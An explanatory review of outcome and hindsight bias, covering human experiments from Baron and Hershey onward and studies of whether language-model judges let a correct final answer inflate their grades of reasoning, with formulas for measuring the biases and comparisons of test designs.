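# Outcome and Hindsight Bias in Language-Model Judges of Reasoning

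## What are outcome bias and hindsight bias, and how do language models judge reasoning?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision or a piece of reasoning better or worse because of its result, when the result adds no information about its quality. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning a result, to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists first measured hindsight bias in people in the 1970s and outcome bias in the 1980s. Both now matter in AI because developers use language models, called judges, to grade the reasoning of other language models, and use the grades in training. If a judge gives the same chain of reasoning a higher grade when it happens to end in the right answer, training on its grades rewards luck along with good reasoning.

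Outcome bias and hindsight bias are easy to confuse. Suppose a surgeon operates when the odds are good and the patient dies. An observer who knew the odds shows outcome bias if they rate the decision as poor because the patient died. An observer shows hindsight bias if learning of the death makes them think it was likely all along. Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias, since a decision looks worse if its bad result seems to have been likely. But outcome bias can also occur without hindsight bias, when an observer still gives the odds correctly but rates the decision lower because of the death.

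### The experiments on people

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tried to isolate that direct effect. They stated the probabilities in the text, so that participants had no reason to revise them, and told participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew. Without that information, participants can reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of facts that only the decision maker had. Once they have those facts, they can learn nothing more about the decision from its result.

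In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to evaluate the quality of the thinking. One vignette described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The two versions of the vignette differ only in whether the operation succeeds or the man dies from it. The mean rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

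Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average. Participants rated the success higher in 44% of individual comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Every participant saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier mark and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

The reader of a medical story may not have all the facts, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 a mean rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Across all such pairs, the gap was 9.91 points. Participants also rated a cautious choice 5.03 points higher when the rejected gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

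In half of the conditions of the last of the five experiments, the unlucky person was the better decision maker. Participants read about a fellow student who drew cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying each $20. The student drew first from a "mystery deck" of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck with 26 red and 26 black cards. Switching is sensible after a black card, which is some evidence that the mystery deck is short of red, but not after a red card, which is some evidence of the opposite. Yet of the 29 participants who read about a winning student, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them in future and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a losing student, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

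People generally did not endorse judging by outcomes. In the first study, the experimenters asked eight participants whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger replication 35 years later, reported in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They preregistered their analysis (published the plan before collecting data) and recruited 707 people online, of whom 692 remained after exclusions. They used only the bypass vignette and showed each participant a single version of it, so nobody could repeat a rating they remembered giving to another version.

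| Study | Who decides | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The replication found an effect of d = 1.10 for the physician's decision and d = 0.77 for the patient's, where d is the difference between the two mean ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. These are large effects for psychology. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the 1988 figures because the design changed, and suggest that their choice of a single scenario may have enlarged them.

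The replication, like the original, had no condition in which participants rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Most of its participants also thought that the outcome *should* count, with an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people said that it should not. They still rated the successful decision higher (d = 0.64), but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08. The evidence that outcomes affect ratings is therefore strong overall, but much weaker for people who think outcomes should not count.

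The classic design for studying hindsight bias includes a group that never learns the result. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave people a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some readers saw only the passage, while others also read a final sentence presenting one of the four as the actual outcome. Readers who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the passage-only group did in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked a further group to answer as they would have without knowing the result, the difference was still 9.2 points. The reported outcome also changed which facts in the passage seemed relevant, which suggests that knowing the result may affect how people grade individual steps of reasoning.

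Attempts to replicate that experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average d of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), was a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference in its main test and a small pooled effect (d = 0.12) in an exploratory one. Many other studies have found hindsight bias with other materials, so these failures cast more doubt on the size and reliability of the effect in this design than on whether the effect exists.

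Most of this work concerns choices under risk. Judge models do something closer to grading a person's reasoning, and the best human comparison for that is a study of medical training. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam to score a trainee's diagnostic reasoning in six written cases. Each case had two plausible diagnoses, and the trainee always settled on one without considering or testing for the other. In one case, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia and never checked for a clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending. In one version the patient recovered, and in the other the patient deteriorated because the trainee had missed the other diagnosis.

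The same reasoning scored 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Dutch system is 6, so the average score was a pass only when the patient recovered. The supervisors also wrote about 31% more negative comments after a bad outcome. About 97% of the points in their feedback dealt with the diagnostic process and hardly any with the outcome, so a reader would see little sign that the outcome had influenced their criticism. The gap did not change when the supervisors scored the case again after writing their feedback.

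The trainee's oversight was real in both versions, so the supervisors were not inventing faults. A supervisor who gave both versions a 5, or both a 6, would have been consistent. The bias lies in the difference between the two marks, so it cannot be detected from a single mark.

### What a judge model receives and what it returns

A judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It is given text containing instructions, the original problem, the response to grade, and sometimes a marking scheme. It replies in text with a single word, a number, a preference between two responses, or a verdict on every step, often with a written justification. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that work from text alone as the standard tool for evaluating open-ended answers. Outcome bias would add to the known weaknesses of these judges. The paper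 lists some of them, including sensitivity to the order of the answers, a preference for long or stylish responses, and a preference for the judge's own writing.

Some judges grade holistically, giving one verdict for the whole response. For example, a prompt printed in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives the judge a question and a model's answer, and asks whether the answer is correct *and* comes with correct reasoning. The judge can reply only "yes" or "no". If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the judge should reply "no", but it has no way to indicate which part was right. If it wrongly replies "yes", it might have missed the flaw, or it might have noticed the flaw and let the correct answer outweigh it.

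Step-level grading requires the judge to assess each step or find the first invalid one. A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whatever the final answer. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical deduction, gives an example in which two solutions derive the conclusion "Controlled" from the facts "Operational" and "Dispensers". The first solution's step is valid because it cites the rule that these two facts together imply the conclusion. The second solution reaches the same conclusion without citing the rule, so its step is invalid. A formal verifier rejected the invalid step, but the language-model evaluators accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

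That failure is distinct from outcome bias, since a judge can pass a bad step because it sounds plausible, regardless of the final answer. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests whether judges notice altered steps, provides similar evidence. When OpenAI's model o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, its explanation tended to use stock phrases of approval, such as "directly follows", instead of arguing that the step was entailed. A count of missed flaws is therefore little evidence of outcome bias by itself. As with the Rotterdam supervisors, testing for outcome bias requires comparing judgments of the same steps when only the result changes.

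Judges also differ in whether they see the solution. A reference-guided judge receives the correct answer or a reference solution along with the work it grades, while a reference-free judge receives only the work. The same model can serve in both roles. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has models look for faulty steps using the same prompt template with and without the correct answer. A judge that cannot solve the problem may need the reference to tell whether the work is right, but the reference also gives it the same information that distorted the human ratings.

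The grades matter most when they become training feedback. Outcome supervision bases that feedback only on the final result. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a simple program can check the result without anyone looking at the reasoning. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), developers typically train reasoning models with a focus on final outcomes and no explicit supervision of the reasoning, which leaves room for flawed arguments that reach correct answers.

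Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps instead, so it can in principle penalise a bad argument that reaches the right answer by luck. Human experts are slow and expensive, so a language model often grades the steps, either directly or through a process reward model (a model trained to score each step). *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* points out that grading steps is also harder than checking an answer, because it involves verifying many intermediate claims. Process supervision keeps its advantage over outcome supervision only to the extent that the step grades do not simply follow the final answer.

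### How the result reaches the judge

There are three ways for a judge to know the result, and they call for different experimental controls.

In the simplest case, the text under review includes the result. A decision vignette might end with "the operation succeeded", which tells the judge that things went well. A worked solution to a math problem ends with its author's answer, such as "42", but the judge usually can't tell from the text alone whether that answer is correct and has to check it.

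When the prompt includes the correct answer, a judge can tell whether a solution's final answer is right by comparing the two, before it examines any of the steps. Experimenters have complete control over whether the judge gets this information, because they decide what goes into the prompt.

The remaining way for a judge to get the answer is to work it out or recall it, and this is harder to prevent. Language models can solve many of the problems they grade, and their training data may include well-known problems with their solutions. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that reasoning models acting as evaluators often solve the problem independently and use their own answer to confirm the one they are grading. A reference-free judge may therefore have the answer as reliably as a reference-guided one. Deleting the last line of the solution does not prevent this, because the judge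 can finish the calculation itself. This problem did not arise in the roulette experiments, where no participant could deduce where the wheel would stop.

A judge with access to tools can inspect the result directly. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, two judges assessed an agent that had moved a database, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also read a false warning presented as coming from an expert. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. Knowing the result makes outcome bias possible, but researchers still have to measure how much weight a judge gives the result.

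## When is it a mistake to let the result affect the grade?

Giving some weight to a result is often good reasoning. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody made a bad decision. Showing that raters take results into account therefore does not show that they are biased.

Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it to determine when letting the result affect a rating becomes a bias. Actor information is known only to the decision maker, judge information only to the rater, and joint information to both. In their experiments, the judge information is the result. A result can legitimately affect a rating if the rater can use it to infer actor information. If a rater doesn't know what odds a surgeon faced, the patient's death is evidence that the odds were poor and that operating was therefore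 a bad idea. The bypass vignette rules out this inference by giving the rater the 8% death rate.

Even a short story must be written carefully to rule out every legitimate use of the result. In a pilot study, Baron and Hershey asked people to predict a physician's future competence, and some gave surgical skill as a reason to count the outcome. That was sensible, because a death during surgery is some evidence about the surgeon. In the main version, Baron and Hershey told participants that other hospital staff performed the procedure. Participants who thought the outcome irrelevant still predicted higher competence after a success, by an average of 3.41 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

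Results can also properly inform a series of similar decisions. With the mystery deck, each card is evidence for the next choice, although it could not have improved the choice that led to it. Baron and Hershey add that judging by results makes most sense when the decision maker has much information that the rater lacks, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the rater about it.

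Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by outcomes is justified. In a reply with the same main title, Lipshitz (1995) says they argued that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", and that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

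Rain makes the grass wet, but concluding from wet grass that it must have rained is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, because a sprinkler could also have wet the grass. Wet grass still makes it more likely that it rained, by an amount that depends on how often the grass is wet without rain. Similarly, a good result can't prove that the reasoning was good, but it can justify a limited increase in confidence that it was.

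### How much a correct answer should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of that increase. Let S mean that every step of a mathematical solution is valid, and C mean that its final answer is correct. Then

$$P(S \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions have sound steps. Sound solutions end in the correct answer 95% of the time, and flawed ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 solutions, 60 are sound and 57 of those have the correct answer, while 40 are flawed and 12 of those have the correct answer anyway. A judge that knows only that the answer is correct should therefore put the probability of sound steps at 57/69, or about 0.83. Of the 31 solutions with a wrong answer, only 3 are sound, so after a wrong answer the probability should be about 0.10. (If every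 step really is valid, a wrong answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a slip in copying out the result or an error in the answer key.)

In this example, a wrong answer is much stronger evidence of a flawed solution than a correct answer is of a sound one. Flawed solutions are 14 times as likely as sound ones to end in a wrong answer, while sound solutions are about 3 times as likely as flawed ones to end in a correct answer.

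The least certain input is usually how often flawed reasoning gets the right answer. A correct answer would raise the probability of sound steps from 0.6 to 0.97 if that happened 5% of the time, but would leave it at 0.6 if that happened 95% of the time.

### When the flaw is on the page

The calculation above is for a judge that has not read the steps. Judges normally have the steps, and whether a step follows from the problem and the earlier steps depends only on their content. A judge that has checked every step correctly already has all the relevant information, like the participants in the roulette experiments, so the final answer adds nothing.

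Real judges make mistakes when they check solutions, so the answer still provides some evidence about the steps. Suppose a judge reports a flaw in 90% of flawed solutions and, by mistake, in 5% of sound ones. If the probability that the steps are sound again starts at 0.6, finding an apparent flaw should reduce it to about 0.08. If the judge then learns that the answer is correct, the probability should rise to about 0.21, assuming that the judge's errors are unrelated to whether the answer is correct. A judge reporting a probability would be right to make that change. But 0.21 is far too low to pass the solution, and a judge that raised the probability to 0.83 would be ignoring the apparent flaw. If the flaw is unmistakable, the probability should stay at zero whatever the answer is.

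If the judge infers its step grades from the answer, developers learn nothing new about the steps, even when the inference is sound.

Written mathematics does leave out one kind of actor information, namely anything the author worked out but didn't write down. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* includes a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip, with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, noted the gap, inferred that the student had used the 15 miles "internally", and gave full marks. That guess about the student is quite plausible, since 25 would be an odd number to reach by accident. But the instructions asked for a strict grade on the validity of the reasoning and listed logical leaps as significant errors. The judge used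 the correct answer, which was evidence about what the author had in mind, to fill a gap in the written argument.

### When every flawed solution has a correct answer

Whether a judge can infer sound steps from a correct answer also depends on which solutions it is grading. In the VAIR dataset, every solution has a flaw in its steps and a correct final answer. If a researcher mixes these with sound solutions that also have correct answers, every solution in the mix has a correct answer. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer then doesn't change the probability that the steps are sound.

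A judge that sees one solution at a time can't detect this. It may be applying a rule that works well on ordinary homework, where flawed solutions usually reach wrong answers. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest that people may extend a generally useful habit of judging by results to cases where it doesn't apply. The habit can be very hard to spot from accuracy figures. A judge that ignored the steps and graded only by whether the final answer was correct would be right on 85 of the 100 invented solutions above, but wrong on every VAIR solution.

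Passing a flawed VAIR solution is still a mistake, because the judge could have checked the steps it was given. But a judge's score on a set of these solutions poorly predicts how often it will be wrong on an ordinary mix.

### Measuring the two biases

Baron and Hershey define outcome bias as the mean rating of cases with good results minus the mean rating of matched cases with bad results. For a judge grading *n* pieces of reasoning, each with two possible results, the same measure is

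$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{score}(\text{steps}_i, \text{good result}) - \text{score}(\text{steps}_i, \text{bad result})\right]$$

A value of zero means the result made no difference on average. For a judge that answers only "yes" or "no", B is the difference between its two acceptance rates. A language model can grade the same text differently on different runs, so researchers need to run each version several times to separate the effect of the result from this noise.

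B measures bias only if the result adds no information. In the invented example, a judge that never saw the steps *should* give a probability of 0.83 after a correct answer and 0.10 after a wrong one, so a gap of 0.73 can occur without bias.

The matching measure for hindsight bias uses probabilities instead of grades:

$$H = \text{mean estimate when told the result} - \text{mean estimate when not told}$$

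Both estimates are of the probability of the same result. A researcher could show a judge the first few steps of a mathematical solution and ask how likely that approach was to produce the correct answer, revealing in only one version that it did. The researcher has to ask how likely the result looked *beforehand* to someone with the same information apart from the result. Otherwise the estimate may change for good reasons. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down, after which the patient either fell or did not. Learning of the fall changed the nurses' probability judgments. That might have been hindsight bias, but the fall might also have suggested that the patient was drowsy or restless, which the colleague could have known.

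Researchers need both measures because outcome bias can occur with or without hindsight bias. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two in a study of 121 people, reported in the conference poster *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* Participants read about a social worker who did not report a child's broken arm, and learned either that the parents were abusive or that they were not. The outcome affected their ratings of the decision, but their estimates of the likelihood of abuse did not account for the effect. One small study of people does not settle how the two biases are related, but it suggests that a judge could have a large B with an H near zero.

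### Comparing the test designs

Researchers can look for outcome bias in several ways, which differ in what they hold fixed.

| Design | What differs between versions | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result swapped | The result, with the earlier work unchanged | How far the result moves the grade, and in which direction | A new final answer may contradict the steps |
| Result hidden | Whether the judge receives the result | Whether success raises grades, failure lowers them, or both | The judge may work out the result itself |
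| Soundness crossed with correctness | The steps and the answer, usually in different solutions | Whether the judge catches fewer flaws when the answer is correct | The solutions may differ in other ways |

Swapping the result works best in vignettes. In the bypass story that Aiyer and colleagues used, for example, either ending fits what comes before. Using language models as judges also avoids the problem of remembered ratings. A model that receives the two versions in separate conversations grades each without access to the other, so researchers can compare its grades pair by pair.

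Swapping the result is a less clean test of bias in mathematics, because the final answer is part of the argument. In an example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, GPT-oss-20B judged an algebra solution that consisted of impressive-sounding jargon followed by the correct answer, which begins with 21a⁵. It accepted the solution. The experimenters then altered the model's internal activations so that it processed the answer as if it began with 22a⁵. The judge now worked through the algebra, found that the coefficient should be 21, and rejected the solution. It gave the wrong coefficient as its reason and did not object to the jargon. But an unbiased judge that had failed to notice the empty reasoning could have changed its verdict in the same way, because the altered solution contained a real error that the original did not.

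*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies an edit by whether it changes the *correct* verdict, which depends on what the judge is grading. Changing the last line of a solution doesn't affect whether the earlier steps are valid, but it changes whether the solution as a whole is right. A fair test would therefore collect a grade for each step and compare only the grades for steps before the edit.

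A researcher can also leave the solution alone and change what the judge is told about it, as the database experiment in *Grounded but Not Immune* did with its false expert warning. For example, the researcher could label the answer correct in one version and incorrect in the other. This doesn't make the solution inconsistent, but a judge that can solve the problem may notice that one label is false.

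Hiding the result provides the baseline that the bypass experiments lacked. If a judge gives a solution 6 with no result, 7 with a good one and 3 with a bad one, most of its outcome bias comes from penalising failure. If its grades do not change when the researcher removes the answer, the answer may not affect its grading, or the judge may have worked out the answer itself. Testing the judge on problems it cannot solve helps to distinguish these explanations. Removing the last line can also lower the grade because the solution looks unfinished.

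The crossed design has four combinations of sound or flawed steps with a correct or wrong answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* uses three of them, omitting solutions with sound steps and a wrong answer, which are hard to construct because valid steps normally lead to the right answer. Without them, the comparison can't show whether a wrong answer lowers the grade of sound steps. The flaws also differ between solutions with correct answers and those with wrong answers, and a judge may miss a deleted step more easily than bad arithmetic, whatever the final answer is.

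*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses the term "fallacy-oversight bias" for judges that ignore errors in the steps and look only at whether the final result is correct. The term is similarly ambiguous, because a judge that overlooks errors may have missed them for some other reason.

A judge that gave every solution 7 out of 10 would get a perfect score on a swap test, with a B of exactly zero, but it would not be a good judge. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both how often a judge keeps its verdict when an edit should make no difference and how often it changes its verdict when an edit should. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The study did not test mathematics or outcome bias, but it shows that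 a judge can be steady and still miss most of what it is supposed to detect. The equivalent check for outcome bias is to put an error in one step, leave the final answer unchanged, and see whether the grade for that step falls.

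## Do language models show these biases when they judge decisions in vignettes?

A few researchers have tested language models by swapping the ending of a short story, which is the cleanest of these designs, but their results conflict. In one experiment on models from 2023, the ending changed most models' ratings far more than it changes people's. In another, a 2025 model rated the bypass operation while playing the part of real survey respondents, and the ending made no significant difference. The experiments used different stories, models, tasks and questions, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

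### Hindsight stories and the models of 2023

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight psychology experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, which are now several generations old. Two of the experiments came from Kneer and Skoczeń's work on hindsight bias. Almeida and colleagues illustrate the bias with two friends who drive home equally drunk, only one of whom hits a pedestrian.

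In Almeida and colleagues' first experiment, a model read a story without its ending and estimated the risk of a bad outcome. It then received its estimate along with either a bad or a neutral ending, and answered six questions. Two were about probability: how likely the bad outcome had been, and how good the protagonist's reasons were for thinking it would not happen. The other four were about recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. They ran each model 100 times, with only one ending per run.

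When Kneer and Skoczeń gave this task to people, the ending affected the answers to every question except the one about recklessness. The largest effect was d = 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the ending affected all six answers, with d between 1.43 and 5.97, even though the models' earlier estimates were available to them.

Gemini Pro's probability answers also shifted (d = 3.00 and 2.70), but its other four answers did not. Only 28 of its 100 runs were usable, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that it was not responding to the task properly. GPT-4 had 99 usable runs, Claude 77 and Llama 54. Llama's estimates already differed between the two groups before it learned the ending (d = 0.60), though both groups had read the same text. That could be chance, or a side effect of discarding nearly half of its runs.

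The very large values of d need some care, because the same gap gives a larger d when answers vary less, and a model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of different people. The average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. With the models' spread, the raw gap behind the largest human effect would give a d of about 1.5 instead of 0.83. The smaller spread could therefore explain the smallest of the model effects, but probably not values of 5 or more. This is a rough estimate, because 0.88 is an average over models and questions. The 100 runs are repeated samples from one model reading the same material, so they show that the effect is stable for that material, but not that it would appear in other stories.

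Some of the shift in the probability answers may be reasonable, because these stories, unlike the bypass one, leave the reader to estimate the risk. The effect sizes do not give the shift in percentage points, so they cannot show how much of it was excessive.

Another reason blame and punishment are doubtful measures of outcome bias is that a rater can favor harsher punishment when someone is hurt without misjudging either decision. Many legal systems, for example, punish a drunk driver who injures someone more severely than one who gets home safely. The questions about recklessness and negligence come closer to measuring how the rater judges the decision itself.

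### Showing both endings at once

In the second experiment, each model saw both endings before answering and gave no estimate beforehand. People become much more consistent under these conditions. The ending still affected all six of their answers, but the largest effect apart from blame and punishment was d = 0.26.

The models responded in different ways. Llama's effects mostly grew. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro showed no significant difference in probability, recklessness or negligence. Claude's effects shrank for some questions and grew for others:

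| Question put to Claude 2.1 | One ending per run (d) | Both endings together (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's reasons to expect no harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

GPT-4 estimated a 50% probability of the bad outcome for both endings in all 99 usable runs, but it assigned much more blame and punishment after the bad ending. If blame counts as a judgment of the decision, this is outcome bias without hindsight bias, a combination that the social worker study hinted at in people. When Gemini Pro was shown one ending at a time, its probability estimates changed with the ending but its blame ratings did not. This is the reverse pattern, though 28 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

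These results also show that a test with both endings in one prompt can miss a bias that appears when a model is given only one. The outcome had no apparent effect on GPT-4's judgments of recklessness when both endings were in the same prompt, but it had a large effect in separate runs. A judge that grades one solution at a time is likewise given only one outcome.

### The bypass operation and digital twins

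The best evidence on outcome bias itself comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset created for building "digital twins", which are language models given one person's survey answers and used to predict that person's answers to new questions. The survey asked 2,058 people in the United States about 500 questions over four waves. One of the questions was the bypass vignette, and each person saw only one version.

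People rated the physician's decision an average of 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, a gap of 0.78 points. When the same people rated the same versions again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04, a gap of 0.60 points.

Toubia and colleagues then gave the vignette to the twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to the rest of the survey but left out the experiments on biases. The twins all rated the decision favourably, from "correct" to "clearly correct", and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) calculated effect sizes from the same responses and found d = 0.493 for the people and −0.017 for the twins. This reanalysis adds no evidence that the finding generalises.

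In the Twin-2K-500 version, the operation carries an 8% risk of death in the story where it succeeds and a 2% risk in the story where it fails. The decision that ends badly is therefore the better one, so the two stories differ in the quality of the decision as well as its result.

People rated the riskier decision higher when it turned out well, so the gap of 0.78 probably understates their outcome bias. The twins' gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a rater who cared only about the odds should rate the 2% operation slightly higher. The twins may have ignored the ending and considered both operations clearly worthwhile, or a small outcome bias may have cancelled out the effect of the difference in risk. The first explanation is simpler and fits the uniformly high ratings, but only a version with equal risks could rule out the second.

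High ratings can also hide an effect because they leave little room for increases. This could have kept success from raising the twins' ratings, but the ratings had plenty of room to fall when the patient died.

### Simulating a person and judging a decision

The twins were told to answer as a particular person would, and the people they imitated rated the two versions differently. Rating both versions alike was therefore a mistake for a twin, but it would be correct for a judge, at least if the odds were equal. It isn't obvious that a result from one task carries over to the other.

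The result may carry over better than expected here, because the personal profiles seem to have made little difference. Wang and colleagues checked whether people who rated the decision more harshly than others who saw the same version had twins that did so too, and found almost no correlation (0.025). *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 19 new studies of people from the same sample. Twins with full profiles predicted individual answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information. Even random answers scored 0.629. The twins' ratings of the physician may therefore be close to what GPT-4.1-mini would have given without a profile.

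Even so, nobody asked the twins to grade the physician's reasoning against a standard or explain their grade. The models in the hindsight experiments were closer to judges because they answered without profiles of particular people, but they too were answering a psychology questionnaire.

The twins were not free of bias in general. Wang and colleagues' calculations for three other classic experiments show how much the results varied:

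| Experiment | People (d) | Twins (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias (bypass operation) | 0.493 | −0.017 |
| Framing (the same choice described as gains or losses) | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Conjunction (a "feminist bank teller" seems likelier than a "bank teller") | 0.786 | 1.884 |
| Anchoring (an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it) | 0.925 | 0.119 |

Other models may also behave differently from GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of the same people with six other models and tested 16 effects, including outcome bias. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the fewest human effects, 5, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most, 11. DeepSeek's earlier V3.1 reproduced only 7. With that much variation within one family of models, a null result from GPT-4.1-mini is weak evidence about any other model. However, we cannot tell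 from these totals which models reproduced outcome bias.

### What the large bias batteries add

Several groups have tested models for dozens of biases at once. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, including hindsight bias, on 20 models. They chose the biases from a list of 188, mainly taking those mentioned most often in management research. GPT-4o filled in templates to create business decisions in 200 scenarios. Each test has a control version and a treatment version, which the model answers in separate calls.

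The score compares how far the two answers lie from reference values:

$$m = k \cdot \frac{|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|}{\max\left(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|\right)}$$

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the answers to the control and treatment versions, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the reference values, and *k* is a constant that depends on the test. Dividing by the larger distance keeps the score between −1 and 1, but equal shifts in the answers can then produce different scores. If both reference values are 0 and *k* is 1, answers of 1 and 2 give a score of magnitude 0.5, while answers of 6 and 7 give 0.14. Scores from this battery therefore can't be compared with the rating gaps from the bypass vignette or with values of d.

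Malberg and colleagues report that each of the 30 biases, including hindsight bias, appeared in at least some of the 20 models. This doesn't show how many models had hindsight bias. A model's hindsight score is also weak evidence about its outcome bias, since GPT-4's results for the two differed.

An average over many biases is even less informative. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports average susceptibility between 17.8% and 57.3%, depending on the model, but also finds that models are much less susceptible to some biases than to others.

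Test batteries for language-model judges have mostly covered other biases, such as those related to the order of the answers, their length, or an appeal to authority. The fallacy-oversight test in *Justice or Prejudice?* comes closest to outcome bias, but it covers errors in reasoning rather than decisions under risk. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for judge biases automatically, includes hindsight bias in a list of candidates drawn from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but being on that list does not show that the bias affects grades.

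Tests of language-model judges show how quickly results can go out of date. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the bias towards an answer's position was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five models from 2026. A bias related to emotional tone tended to be larger in the newer models, at 29 to 38 points, compared with 17 and 30 in the two older ones. Newer models are therefore not reliably less biased, and the hindsight results for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 may overstate or understate the bias in their successors.

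### Has the model seen the story before?

The bypass vignette dates from 1988, and training data probably contains many descriptions of it. Peng and colleagues raise this problem for tests of digital twins in general, because researchers have often validated the twins on famous experiments.

Remembered facts can hide a bias such as anchoring. Toubia and colleagues asked the twins two questions after showing them a high or low number. The number affected their estimates of the height of the tallest redwood tree. It didn't affect their estimates of how many African countries are in the United Nations, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54, apparently from memory.

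Having memorised texts about the bypass vignette could make a model either more or less likely to show the bias. Such a text may report that people rate the success higher, a pattern the model could repeat, but it usually also explains that the ending shouldn't count, a lesson the model could apply. Kneer and Skoczeń published their hindsight study in 2023, the same year the four models came out, so the models are less likely to have memorised that study, although stories about drunk drivers and bad luck are much older.

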